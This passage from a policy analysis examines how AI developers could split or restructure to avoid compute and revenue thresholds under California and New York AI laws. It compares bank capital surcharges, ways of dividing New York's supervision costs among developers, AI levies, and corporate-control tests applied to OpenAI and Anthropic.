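Developers also have ordinary reasons to train one model in several data centres. Ball's example is electricity, since it may be easier to find two gigawatts in each of five places than ten gigawatts in one. In his 2024 article, he argued that this kind of training would undermine both compute thresholds and customer-identification rules, because it could hide the full scale of a training run from the government. He didn't worry much about the leading companies doing this, but thought some other developer might.

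The technique requires sites to exchange updates to the model constantly, and the distance between them slows this down. Ball didn't know whether it would work across data centres with different owners or different types of chip, but he expected progress because almost everyone in AI research would benefit, including large companies short of power and universities with only a few hundred chips each.

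His argument is strongest against the cluster threshold in the 2023 order, which counted only machines in a single data centre. A developer that used several sites because no single site had enough power might not have had a cluster large enough to report. The later federal proposal and SB 1047 dropped the single-data-centre condition, though both still required fast connections between the machines.

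The argument is weaker against thresholds for models. Alder's 1.6 × 10^26 operations count in full whether it performs them in one building or five, and it can apply the European Commission's formula to each site and add the results. Using several sites doesn't change Alder's duties, but it makes the figures harder for an outsider to confirm, because the records are in several places.

Seferis and Fist later found that it is probably feasible to detect when a developer has divided training to stay below a threshold, if cloud firms identify their customers and report large jobs to each other or to a regulator. The AI laws enacted in California, New York, Illinois and the EU require neither. Seferis and Fist expect the main obstacle to be political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a common procedure.

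Identifying customers would also have to include identifying their owners. If Alder's two subsidiaries rented from different cloud firms, the regulator could combine their records only if it knew the subsidiaries had the same parent.

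## The case for letting a real separation change the result

Suppose a regulator finds that two customers of different cloud firms have different parent companies, and that neither parent has any power over the other's business. A rule with full splitting invariance would still give the two customers the same total burden as one company of their combined size. There are good reasons not to adopt such a rule, because it would make exemptions for small firms impossible and ignore any change in danger from putting different people in charge.

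### Small firms and their exemption

Suppose two unrelated laboratories each have revenue of $300 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Neither is a large frontier developer, but a merged company with $600 million would be one. A fully invariant law would have to remove this difference in one of two ways. It could exempt the merged company, but then two such companies could merge into an exempt one with $1.2 billion, and so on until everyone was exempt. Or it could treat the two laboratories as one large developer while they are still separate. Then a hundred start-ups with $10 million each would count as a company with $1 billion, and a founder could owe new duties because strangers had founded other companies. Only a charge at one fixed percentage, with no exemption, avoids this choice.

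California's revenue test depends on not combining the revenue of unrelated companies. In July 2025, the state's bill covered anyone who had trained a model above 10^26 operations, whatever they earned. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then added a revenue threshold, initially $100 million, so that the bill would not place "undue burdens on smaller startups". If the duties cost every company $3 million a year, they would take up 30 percent of revenue for a company earning $10 million and less than 0.04 percent for one earning $8 billion.

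Arnold and Bernardo recommend exemptions for small businesses and tiered duties, under which smaller firms would file some reports but not run the same evaluations as large ones. They argue that these measures often relieve a struggling group better than moving the threshold for everybody. Both measures treat two small firms differently from one large firm, so requiring the same result after every split would rule them out.

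This argument is about what firms can afford, but small firms can still build dangerous models. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required the Attorney General to tell the legislature if developers with fewer resources might create substantial catastrophic risk, but adding those developers to the law would have taken a new statute. A legislature that exempts small firms accepts some risk in return for lower costs. That risk would be smaller if separation itself made developers safer.

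### How separation can lower the danger

Alder's sale to unrelated owners, split (c), replaces one strong model with two weaker ones. Separate development can also keep one fault from affecting every user. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, citing the *International AI Safety Report*, warns that a flaw in one widely used model could disrupt a whole sector such as healthcare or finance. If hospitals used two models with different flaws, a failure in one would leave the other working.

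Separate security has a less obvious effect. Suppose thieves have a 5 percent chance each year of breaking into any one network, and a break-in at one firm doesn't make a break-in at the other more likely.

| Yearly outcome | Both models on one network | One model on each of two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves take at least one model | 5% | 9.75% |
| Thieves take both models | 5% | 0.25% |
| Average number of models stolen | 0.1 | 0.1 |

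Separation makes it almost twice as likely that at least one model is stolen, but very unlikely that both are. It therefore lowers the expected harm only if losing both models is more than twice as bad as losing one. That could be true of Ball and Ramakrishnan's AI agent and biological model, because a thief could combine them. It is probably not true of two similar models, because the second would add little to what the thief could do with the first.

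### How separation can raise it

By the same arithmetic, one company is safer than two if both new firms receive a copy of the same weights. A theft from either firm would then release the whole model, so the yearly chance of a theft rises from 5 to 9.75 percent. To bring it back to 5 percent, each firm would have to cut its own chance of a break-in to about 2.5 percent, perhaps with half of the old security budget.

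The firms may also share weaknesses. If both keep Alder's software and suppliers, an attack that works on one will probably work on the other, so separate networks protect them much less than the table suggests. An undivided Alder would have repaired both networks after the first attack, but two rivals might not warn each other.

A sale can also weaken oversight. The committee quotes the statement in California's policy report that frontier laboratories "possess the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks". After a sale, neither firm has all of that information about Alder's old model. Each might see a few odd incidents and dismiss them, where a single safety team would have noticed a pattern. If both firms also leave the upper tier, the regulator no longer receives the documents that could have helped it notice the pattern itself.

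Both sides argue from plausible mechanisms. The committee explains why dependence on a few models is dangerous, but it doesn't estimate how much safer a second developer would make people. A regulator could check the facts that determine whether the mechanisms operate, and those facts differ between Alder's two subsidiaries in split (a) and its sale in split (c).

| Claim | What must be true | Split (a), two subsidiaries | Split (c), a sale |
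|---|---|---|---|
| Models are smaller | Each part trains and uses only a smaller model | No, the model is unchanged | Yes for new models, no for the old one |
| Theft does less damage | Networks, staff and models are separate | Probably not | Yes, once the buyers build their own systems |
| No single flaw affects everyone | Each part develops its own model | No | Increasingly, as new models replace the old one |
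| More copies of weights exist | Both parts hold the same model | Only if Alder makes a second copy | Depends on the terms of sale |
| Weaknesses are duplicated | Both parts keep the same software and suppliers | Yes, but Alder had them before | Yes at first |
| Nobody oversees the whole | No manager has access to both parts | No, the parent still does | Yes |

Split (a) gives no reason to reduce Alder's duties, and a second copy of the weights would be a reason to increase them. Split (c) probably lowers the danger from future models, but the danger from the old one depends largely on who gets it. If both buyers take a copy, that danger may rise while their duties fall. A firm that acquires the weights has not trained the model, so in the American states it might have no duties for holding them. A legislature could close this gap by keeping the heavier duties on every firm that holds the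 old weights until it deletes them, while applying lighter duties to the smaller new models.

### The capital surcharge on the largest banks

Under American banking law, a split already counts only if it is more than a formality. Banks must fund part of their business with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything. The required amount is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more.

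The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) divides a large bank's capital requirement into three parts. Every large bank has a minimum of 4.5 percent and a buffer of at least 2.5 percent that depends partly on a yearly test of how the bank would fare in a severe recession. Global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the wider financial system, also have a surcharge of at least 1 percent. In 2026, the surcharge is 4.5 percent for JPMorgan Chase, 3.5 percent for Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, 3 percent for Bank of America and Morgan Stanley, 1.5 percent for Wells Fargo and BNY Mellon, and 1 percent for State Street. PNC has the same minimum and buffer as JPMorgan but no surcharge, so its total requirement is 7 percent, compared with 11.5 percent for JPMorgan.

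The Federal Reserve bases the surcharge on a score, which it uses as a proxy for the harm that a bank's failure would do to the financial system. More capital makes failure less likely, so a bank whose failure would do more harm has to hold more capital.

Under the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), the company at the top of a group currently computes a score every year from figures for the whole group. The score measures the group's share of worldwide totals in five equally weighted categories: size, links to other financial firms, how hard its services would be to replace, complexity, and activity across borders. If the score is 130 or more, a surcharge applies. The company then computes a second score, which replaces the category for hard-to-replace services with a measure of short-term funding from financial markets, and is subject to the higher of the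 two surcharges. On the second scale, the surcharge is 1 percent for 130 to 229 points and rises by half a percentage point with each further band of 100 points.

An invented bank, Cedar, has $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets. It has 300 points on the first scale and 570 on the second, including 100 from short-term funding. The second score gives the higher surcharge, 3 percent. The table shows what happens if Cedar moves half its business into a subsidiary or breaks into two equal, independent banks that do no business with each other.

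| Structure | Second score | Surcharge | Total surcharge capital | Total capital for the 4.5% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar undivided | 570 | 3% | $30 billion | $45 billion |
| Cedar with a new subsidiary | 570 | 3% | $30 billion | $45 billion |
| Two independent banks | 335 each | 2% each | $20 billion | $45 billion |

The subsidiary changes nothing because Cedar's parent still computes one score for the group. The break-up saves $10 billion because each half has a lower score and so a lower rate. Each half has 150 points on the first scale, so both still owe a surcharge. If Cedar had started with 250 points, each half would have had 125 and owed no surcharge. The minimum stays at $45 billion throughout because it is proportional.

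Each new bank scores more than half of Cedar's total because the present rule measures short-term funding as a ratio to risk-weighted assets. The split halves both amounts and leaves the ratio unchanged, so each bank keeps all 100 of Cedar's points for funding. In March 2026, the Federal Reserve proposed measuring the dollar amount instead. If nothing else in the rule changed, each bank would then have 50 points for funding and 285 in total. Each would face a surcharge of 1.5 percent, and together they would need $15 billion in capital to meet it.

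The proposal would also narrow the score bands. At present, a one-point increase that moves Cedar into a higher band can require it to hold $5 billion more capital, so selling a small division could bring a large reward. The proposal would also replace some year-end figures with averages over the year, making it harder for a bank to lower its score by shrinking briefly in December. As of December 1, the Federal Reserve had not completed the new framework, but Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, expected it to do so shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

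Regulators can agree on the direction of such a rule without agreeing on how steep it should be. Gandel (2026), in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*, reports that JPMorgan's surcharge is only 2.5 percent on the latest international list. However, the Federal Reserve sets the figure for American banks.

The comparison supports the design more than it supports any particular number for AI. Banks report detailed figures on their size and connections, while the American AI laws have no comparable score for the harm a developer could cause. The surcharge also doesn't measure whether Cedar's two halves would fail together. If both had made the same bad loans, breaking up the bank would have removed less danger than the lower scores imply. Splitting an AI developer would likewise remove less danger if both new firms had the same security fault.

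### Formal splits and real separations

The banking rule suggests that AI laws should keep the total burden the same after a formal split but may let it change after a real separation. The total could then fall, as with the bank surcharge, or rise, as when two firms must each secure a copy of the same weights.

An owner would rarely sell half a company just to escape a reporting duty. Alder, for example, would give up a business with revenue of $400 million a year to save perhaps $3 million. But in some arrangements the owner gives up much less than in a sale, and the principle is hardest to apply to these.

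### A spin-off with a ten-year contract

Suppose Alder moves its training staff into a new company, Rowan, and gives Rowan's shares to Alder's shareholders, none of whom holds more than a few percent. Rowan has its own directors and a ten-year contract to supply all of Alder's models for $200 million a year. Alder keeps its customers and the $800 million they pay.

Rowan then trains Alder's next model with 1.6 × 10^26 operations. If the two companies are independent, Rowan's revenue is too low for the upper tier, and Alder has not trained the model. Unless the state could show that Alder still controlled Rowan or had used the computing power itself, no company would be required to have a safety framework for the model, even though the same model would reach the same customers as before.

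A long contract doesn't by itself make this a formal split, since a carmaker can buy all its batteries from one supplier without running the supplier. The test is who makes the decisions that the safety duties concern. Suppose Rowan's managers thought the next model too dangerous and wanted to hold it back. If they would owe Alder a penalty they could afford, the separation is probably real. If Alder could take over the training run, or if the penalty would bankrupt Rowan, Alder still has the final say and the law should count the two together. It could limit this to models made under the contract, so that Alder's revenue would not count against Rowan's work for other customers.

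### A subsidiary with an independent board

Now suppose Alder keeps all the shares in its laboratory but appoints outside directors, who alone decide what to train and when to release it. This could make the laboratory safer, since the directors might refuse a release that Alder's managers wanted. But Alder could then replace them. Because Alder keeps control and the laboratory can still draw on its money, the law should count this as a formal split. The laboratory can still describe the board as a precaution in its safety framework.

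The case is harder if Alder permanently gives outside trustees the right to choose the directors and keeps only the right to dividends. Alder can no longer order a release or combine the laboratory's model with its own, which favours treating the laboratory as separate. But if Alder still pays for the training, the laboratory doesn't need the protection a small firm needs from the cost of a safety framework. It would be sensible to count Alder's revenue when deciding how much the laboratory must do, and to make the laboratory's directors responsible for doing it. The state laws can't count Alder's revenue if Alder has truly given up control, because they add only the revenue of affiliates. To change that, a legislature would have to count the revenue of a developer's main funder as well.

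## How to divide the cost of AI supervision among developers that can split

From January 1, 2027, New York will charge large frontier developers for the cost of supervising them. The developers share a single bill, so if one of them lowers its share by splitting, the others pay more. If each company were instead charged a fixed rate on its own revenue, the state would bear the loss.

### New York's "pro rata shares"

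The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the RAISE Act, requires the Department of Financial Services to charge large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for the expenses of administering the Act, including indirect costs.

The first bills may total roughly $10 million a year. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state budget sets aside $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to carry out the Act. Some of that may be a one-time cost, and the department may not recover all of it from developers.

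"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the section doesn't specify in proportion to what. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reports that the governor's list of duties in September included "pay assessments", but it gives no amount or formula. The registration portal opened on November 10, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide published after that, gives the department's deadline for quarterly risk summaries but says only that assessment payments "require attention". The department may have chosen a formula, but none of these accounts mentions one.

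New York already charges other industries for their supervision, and it divides the cost in several ways. The New York State Senate's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department* also uses "pro rata" for insurers, but it specifies a base, the premiums that insurers write on risks in New York. For banks, the same section lets the superintendent, who heads the department, decide the proportions, and Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* includes a separate regulation on banking assessments. Pharmacy benefit managers, which run prescription-drug plans for health insurers, pay in whatever proportions the superintendent considers "just and reasonable", according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Insurance Law Section 2914* (2022).

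The legislature could have given the department the same freedom over AI developers. Because it wrote "pro rata" instead, the department probably has to use a consistent measure, though it can choose which. Revenue is the obvious candidate, since the Act already uses it to identify large developers. Equal shares might also count as "pro rata", in proportion to the number of companies, but this stretches the term's ordinary meaning. The department could settle the matter by regulation, because the amended Act gives it "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

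### A $10 million bill and five developers

Suppose the bill is $10 million and five developers have revenues of $60, $40, $30, $10 and $10 billion. The $40 billion firm splits into two affiliates with $20 billion each. If both have trained a model above 10^26 operations, both are large frontier developers and must file. The table shows what each developer pays under three formulas, in millions of dollars. The last column covers the case where only one affiliate has trained such a model.

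| Developer's revenue | Equal shares, before | Equal shares, after | Own revenue, before and after | Whole group's revenue charged to each affiliate, after | Own revenue, only one affiliate files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | 2.00 | 1.67 | 4.00 | 3.16 | 4.62 |
| $40 billion (splits) | 2.00 | 3.33 | 2.67 | 4.21 | 1.54 |
| $30 billion | 2.00 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 1.58 | 2.31 |
| $10 billion, each of two | 2.00 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.77 |

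With equal shares, the split turns five payers into six. The divided firm pays two sixths of the bill instead of one fifth, and each rival saves about $333,000. Firms can lower their payments by merging. If the two $10 billion firms had merged instead, they would have paid $2.5 million together, down from $4 million, and each of the other three would have paid $500,000 more.

If each affiliate pays according to its own revenue, nobody gains or loses from the split, because total revenue is still $150 billion and the two affiliates together still have $40 billion of it.

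The department could easily adopt the third formula by mistake, because the Act defines a large developer by the revenue of the whole group. It would then bill each affiliate on the group's full $40 billion. The total revenue counted would rise to $190 billion, and the divided firm would pay $4.21 million. Its rivals would together save $1.54 million, and the largest would get more than half of that.

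But the own-revenue formula fails if only one affiliate files. The other affiliate isn't a frontier developer, so its $20 billion isn't counted. The group's bill falls from $2.67 million to $1.54 million, and its rivals pay the difference. If a group kept nearly all its sales outside the company that trains the model, leaving that company with revenue of only $2 billion, the group would pay about $179,000.

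Group aggregation would prevent both problems if the department calculated one share for each group and divided it among the affiliates that file. In the example, two filing affiliates would pay $1.33 million each, and a single filing affiliate would pay $2.67 million.

Charging on the group's revenue has an awkward result for a laboratory with a large parent in another business. Suppose the retailer with $30 billion in revenue and a laboratory earning $20 million joined the original five developers. The laboratory would owe $1.67 million, about 8 percent of what it earns, mostly because of the retailer's grocery sales. It would owe about $1,300 if charged on its own revenue. The department could count only the group's revenue from AI, but many firms sell AI as one feature of a larger product, so somebody would have to decide how much of the price was for AI.

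The choice of formula also affects firms near the $500 million threshold. If Alder, with revenue of $800 million, joined the original five, it would owe about $1.67 million under equal shares and about $53,000 in proportion to revenue. Under equal shares, Alder would pay 0.2 percent of its revenue, while the largest developer would pay less than 0.003 percent. Alder would therefore have a much stronger reason to stay out of the upper tier than under the proportional formula, for instance by selling part of its business.

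Some companies will also merge or be sold between the year the department measures and the day it sends the bill. New York's charge on motor insurers, set out in Public.Law's *N.Y. Insurance Law Section 5207*, is based on premiums from the last complete calendar year. If an insurer has merged into another company, it or its successor still owes the charge on the premiums it wrote before the merger. The RAISE Act's assessment clause has no such provision.

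### Why proportional shares are the only neutral ones

The earlier proof that a neutral charge must be proportional assumed that each company's charge depended only on its own base. A company's share of a fixed bill also depends on the other companies' bases, but under fairly weak conditions the proportional formula is still the only neutral one.

Let C be the bill and R the total revenue of all the developers. The conditions are:

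- A split or merger changes neither C nor R.
- No share is negative, and the shares add up to C.
- The formula works for any number of companies, including companies with no revenue.
- When a company divides, or any group of companies merges, the combined share of those involved stays the same.

The proof begins by supposing that the $40 billion firm's four rivals merge into one company with $110 billion in revenue. By the last condition, their combined share wouldn't change. The shares must still add up to C, so the $40 billion firm's share wouldn't change either. That share therefore can't depend on how the other $110 billion is divided. It can depend only on the firm's own revenue, on R and C, and perhaps on the firm's name.

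What a company pays doesn't depend on its name. If a firm creates an empty subsidiary, the total that the two companies pay can't change, so a company with no revenue pays nothing. If the firm then moves all its revenue into the subsidiary, the total still can't change, so the subsidiary pays exactly what the firm used to pay.

A single function s(x) therefore gives the share of any company with revenue x. Splitting a company must leave its total unchanged, so s(x + y) = s(x) + s(y). This is Cauchy's equation again, and because shares can't be negative, the only solution is a fixed percentage of revenue. One company with all the revenue would pay the whole bill, so the percentage is C/R and the share is

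s(x) = C × x / R.

In the example, every developer pays $66.67 per million dollars of revenue.

Economists reached this result while studying several different problems. In *Equity Considerations in Traditional Full Cost Allocation Practices* (1981), Rajiv Banker studied how a business charges overhead to its departments. Accountants often do this in proportion to some measure of each department's activity, and Banker derived the practice from general principles about what should happen when departments merge or divide. Hervé Moulin's *Equal or Proportional Division of a Surplus, and Other Methods* (1987) considered whether some partners in a joint venture could increase their share of the gains by shifting their recorded costs among themselves. M. Angeles de Frutos studied creditors in *Coalitional Manipulations in a Bankruptcy Problem* (1999). Paying every creditor the same amount, up to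 what it is owed, gives a large creditor a reason to split its claim, while making every creditor bear the same loss gives creditors a reason to merge. The final version of the theorem by Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, published in 2007, covers these problems in one framework.

The first condition is the most likely to fail in practice. Two affiliates may file separate frameworks, and the department has to read both. Suppose this adds $300,000 to the $10 million bill. If the bill is divided by revenue, the group that split would pay only $80,000 of the increase, and its rivals would pay $220,000 for a reorganization they had no part in. The department could charge the extra cost directly to the group, or avoid most of it by accepting a joint filing. Either approach would treat a formal split neutrally, because the group would pay more only if its split made supervision more expensive.

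### Charging each developer for the cost it adds

That remedy suggests a different principle, under which developers pay for the work they cause. This is difficult to apply because much of the cost is shared. The department needs one portal and one group of experts whether it supervises three developers or five, so the cost each developer adds depends on which others the department already supervises.

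The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, solves this by averaging. Imagine that the developers arrive one at a time, and each pays whatever its arrival adds to the cost. The Shapley value is a developer's average payment over all possible orders of arrival. If N is the set of n developers and c(S) is the cost of supervising a group S, developer i pays

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ c(S ∪ {i}) − c(S) ],

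where the sum covers every group S that doesn't include i. The second bracket is the cost that i adds to S, and the first is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

This is attractive if the aim is to make developers pay for the work they cause, but splitting can change the result. Suppose one developer, Elm, has one model and another, Fir, has two. Supervising all three costs $9 million. Fir then moves each of its models into a separate subsidiary.

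| What the department must spend | Elm, before | Fir, before | Elm, after | Fir's subsidiaries together, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 million for any number of models | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 6 |
| $3 million for one model, $9 million for two or three | 1.5 | 7.5 | 3 | 6 |

*(Shapley value, in millions of dollars)*

In the first row, the department needs the same staff and equipment for one model as for three. The first company to arrive pays the full cost, and each company is equally likely to be first, so they all pay equal shares. Splitting therefore raises Fir's total from $4.5 million to $6 million.

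In the second row, a small team can supervise one model, but supervising two or three requires a testing laboratory. Before the split, Elm pays $3 million if it arrives first and nothing if it arrives second, an average of $1.5 million. Fir pays the remaining $7.5 million. After Fir splits in two, the three identical companies pay $3 million each, so Fir's share falls by $1.5 million and Elm's rises by the same amount.

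Under the same formula, a developer that splits therefore pays more in one case and less in the other, depending on how supervision costs grow. If shares were proportional to the number of models, Elm would have paid $3 million and Fir $6 million in both cases, before and after the split.

A different way of averaging wouldn't help, because the cost figures in the first row contain no information about size. Any formula that recovers the full cost and treats indistinguishable companies alike must charge each of the two companies $4.5 million before the split and each of the three $3 million after it, so Fir's total rises from $4.5 million to $6 million. The proportional formula avoids this only because it also uses the number of models or the amount of revenue, which shows that each subsidiary is half of the original Fir.

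In *Collusion Properties of Values* (1994), Hans Haller studied the reverse case, in which two players agree to act as one. This can change their combined Shapley value, but not their combined Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf value is a related average that gives equal weight to every group a player could join. But Banzhaf values don't generally add up to the total cost, so a regulator that used them would collect too much or too little. In *Merging and Splitting in Cooperative Games* (2012), Peter Knudsen and Lars Peter Østerdal proved further impossibility results for wider classes of problems.

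New York could still use the idea for part of its bill. If an examiner spends 400 hours on one developer's incident, the department knows who caused that cost and can charge that developer directly. It needs a formula only for the remaining shared costs, and a proportional formula is safer for those.

### The European Union's fee on large platforms

The EU has already charged online platforms for their supervision in this way. The Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission supervises them and recovers its costs through a yearly fee. A provider's share depends on how many users its services have, but its fee can't exceed 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income in the previous financial year.

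A share based on users is close to proportional, but users are harder to add up than revenue because one person can use several services. If a platform with 100 million users splits into two services, and 20 million people use both, each service may have 60 million users. The counted total rises to 120 million, which raises the owner's share of the bill. If a platform with 80 million users splits into two services with 40 million different users each, both fall below the threshold and neither pays. Dividing users this way to avoid a fee would be drastic, since people mostly join a social network because others are on it.

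The cap is a larger departure from neutrality. A provider that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has, and the Commission has to recover the cost from other providers. Meta complained that this left profitable companies paying a disproportionate amount. If the Commission applied the cap to each subsidiary's own profit, a group could also lower its fee by placing its users in a subsidiary that earned little and booking its profits elsewhere. Using the whole group's profit would prevent this.

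Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023, and on September 10, 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set them. The Commission had adopted its method for counting users in those individual decisions. The court considered the method an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block. The court didn't reject basing the fee on the number of users. It kept the effects of the annulled decisions in place for up to twelve months after the judgment became final, to give the Commission time to adopt the method in a delegated act.

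The judgment has no force in New York, where different rules govern what an agency must put in a regulation, but the New York department faces a similar decision. If it first revealed its base in developers' bills, a developer with a large bill could challenge both the choice and how the department made it. If it adopted a regulation beforehand, developers could comment on the treatment of affiliates before anyone knew who would gain from it. The New York State Senate also lets the AI office within the department decide what the disclosure statement must contain, which could presumably include each affiliate's revenue.

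The office must also publish a list of the large developers that have filed, so that each can see who else is sharing the bill. Because the total is fixed, each has a reason to complain if a rival is missing. In the example, if the $60 billion firm were missing from the list, the $40 billion firm would pay $4.44 million instead of $2.67 million.

### Levies on revenue, tokens, compute and profit

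Other proposals would tax AI companies at a set rate, usually to share the gains from AI more widely rather than to pay for supervision. They tend to specify the tax base more clearly than New York's law does, and some bases are less affected than others when a company splits.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested a "token tax" in an interview with Axios in May 2025. It would give the government perhaps 3 percent of the revenue an AI company makes when customers use its models. A flat rate like this is neutral to splitting except in how it treats internal sales. Suppose Alder's laboratory licenses its model to Alder's sales subsidiary for $100 million, and the subsidiary earns $800 million from customers. The tax would be $24 million if it covered only outside sales, $27 million if it covered both companies' gross revenue, and $3 million if it covered only the company that owns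 the model. In the last case, Alder could reduce the tax further by lowering the internal price, which it sets itself.

Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood consider taxes on the use of AI in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025), including taxes on **tokens**, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Splitting Alder wouldn't change how many tokens its model produces, but ownership could still affect the tax if it applied only to tokens that a company sells. Suppose the rate is 10 cents per million tokens and a software firm buys 50 trillion tokens a year from an independent developer. The tax is $5 million. If the software firm bought the developer, it would no longer have to buy tokens, and a tax on sales would fall to zero. Taxing tokens when a model produces them would remove this reason to merge, though the government would have to measure use inside companies. A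 developer could also redesign how its model divides text. If each token held 25 percent more text on average, the same work would need 20 percent fewer tokens, without any change in ownership.

A levy on **training compute** at a fixed rate per operation withstands splitting best, because the separate firms together pay what the single developer would have paid. It only needs a rule on whether the owner of the chips or the developer pays. To be neutral, the levy has to charge for each operation once, when it is performed, rather than use the cumulative count that works best for a threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and two other firms each build on it with a further 0.2 × 10^26. The three models' cumulative totals add up to 4 × 10^26, although the firms performed only 1.6 × 10^26 operations. A levy on the cumulative totals would charge for the first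 training run three times and make building on another company's model more expensive than the additional training justifies.

An exemption would end that neutrality, as it does for revenue. If the levy exempted any company that performed fewer than 10^26 operations, two Alder sister companies that each did half the training would owe nothing.

**Profit** is the base in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), in which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In their illustrative schedule, a company gives nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of the world's yearly output, 1 percent of profits between that level and 1 percent of world output, and much higher percentages of profits above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with profits of $200 billion would give $1 billion, but two companies with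 profits of $100 billion each would give nothing.

The exemption and the rising rates are meant to ensure that the clause costs companies almost nothing unless they become enormously profitable. Applying the schedule to the group's combined profit would keep the obligation at $1 billion after a formal split. A real separation could still end the obligation, but if two independent companies each earned $100 billion, neither would have made the kind of profit the clause was written for.

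## Whether regulators can tell who controls a developer

Group aggregation works only if a regulator can establish which companies have the same controller. That is easy when a parent owns all of a subsidiary, but much harder when a cloud company owns a seventh of a developer, rents it chips for ten years and sells its models. The state laws don't define control, so a court would have to borrow a definition. California's general corporation law has two. For most purposes, control is the power to direct a company's management and policies, but for some it is holding more than half of the votes. Who controls a developer can therefore depend on which definition the court uses.

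### Four tests of control

The simplest test of control is whether someone has more than half of a company's votes. Whoever does can normally choose the directors, and the company's records show who that is. The test misses investors who control a company by contract, or with fewer votes because the rest are spread among many shareholders.

**The American bank test** starts lower, at 25 percent of a voting class or the choice of most directors, and also covers any other "controlling influence". Investors long had to work out what this meant from decades of guidance and rulings, some of them unpublished, according to Arnold & Porter (2020). The Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020) replaced much of the guesswork with presumptions, which an investor can try to rebut. The rule has four steps of voting ownership, and an investor with more votes must have weaker ties of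 other kinds. An investor avoids the main presumptions if it stays within every limit in its row:

| Investor's share of any voting class | Share of board seats | Business with the investor, as share of the company's revenue or expenses | Share of total equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Under half | No limit | Under a third |
| 5–9.99% | Under a quarter | Under 10% | Under a third |
| 10–14.99% | Under a quarter | Under 5% | Under a third |
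| 15–24.99% | Under a quarter | Under 2% | Under a quarter |

A contract that seriously restricts the company's decisions also creates a presumption of control if the investor has a stake of 5 percent or more. A contract to manage the company does so whatever the size of the stake. Morrison Foerster's *Federal Reserve Issues Final Rule on Control Regulations* points out that the Federal Reserve can find control on the facts of a particular case even if no presumption applies.

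**Decisive influence** is the test for control in EU merger law. An investor controls a company if shares, contracts or anything else would let it exercise decisive influence, whether or not it does so. The test sets no percentage threshold. Under the European Commission's guidance, a minority investor usually has decisive influence if it can veto the budget, the business plan or the choice of senior managers. A veto that only protects its investment, for example against the issue of new shares, is not enough. A long supply contract rarely gives control by itself, but it may when combined with a shareholding if the company depends on the supplier. This test covers more arrangements than a vote count does, but the regulator has to read the contracts to apply it.

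**Consolidation in company accounts** means that one company includes another's results in its own. A majority of votes usually determines whether it must. Where votes don't show who is in charge, American rules use a two-part test, which Microsoft describes in its annual report for the year to June 2026. The investor must have the power to direct the activities that matter most to the company's economic performance, and it must be in a position where it could bear significant losses or receive significant benefits. Large companies and their auditors already apply this test every year, so using it would take a regulator little extra work. But someone who has the power and no money at stake would fail the test, because they meet only the first condition.

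The table applies the tests to four developers as they stood at the end of November 2026.

| Developer | Majority of votes | US bank test | EU decisive influence | Company accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Foundation and OpenAI, if the right to appoint directors counts as votes | Foundation and OpenAI, probably also Microsoft | Foundation and OpenAI; Microsoft only if it has a strategic veto | Probably foundation and OpenAI; not Microsoft |
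| Anthropic | Anthropic and its founders' company | Anthropic, founders' company and trust; Amazon and Google not presumed | Anthropic with trust, founders' company or both; Amazon or Google only if contracts give them enough power | Anthropic and its subsidiaries |
| SpaceX | SpaceX, its AI business and Cursor | Same | Same | Same |
| Google DeepMind | The whole Alphabet group | Same | Same | Same |

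### OpenAI, its foundation and Microsoft

In October 2025, OpenAI's commercial business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept control, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. OpenAI said at the time that the foundation would appoint all the company's directors and could replace them. The foundation therefore controls the company under any test that considers who chooses the board. A test that counted only shares might miss this control, because the foundation owned about a quarter of the company after the change.

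Microsoft has an interest of about 25 percent in OpenAI "on an as-converted basis", meaning the share it would have if securities convertible into ordinary stock were converted. Microsoft describes OpenAI as a related party but does not consolidate it. It also reports $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI for the year to June 2026, including payments under a revenue-sharing agreement.

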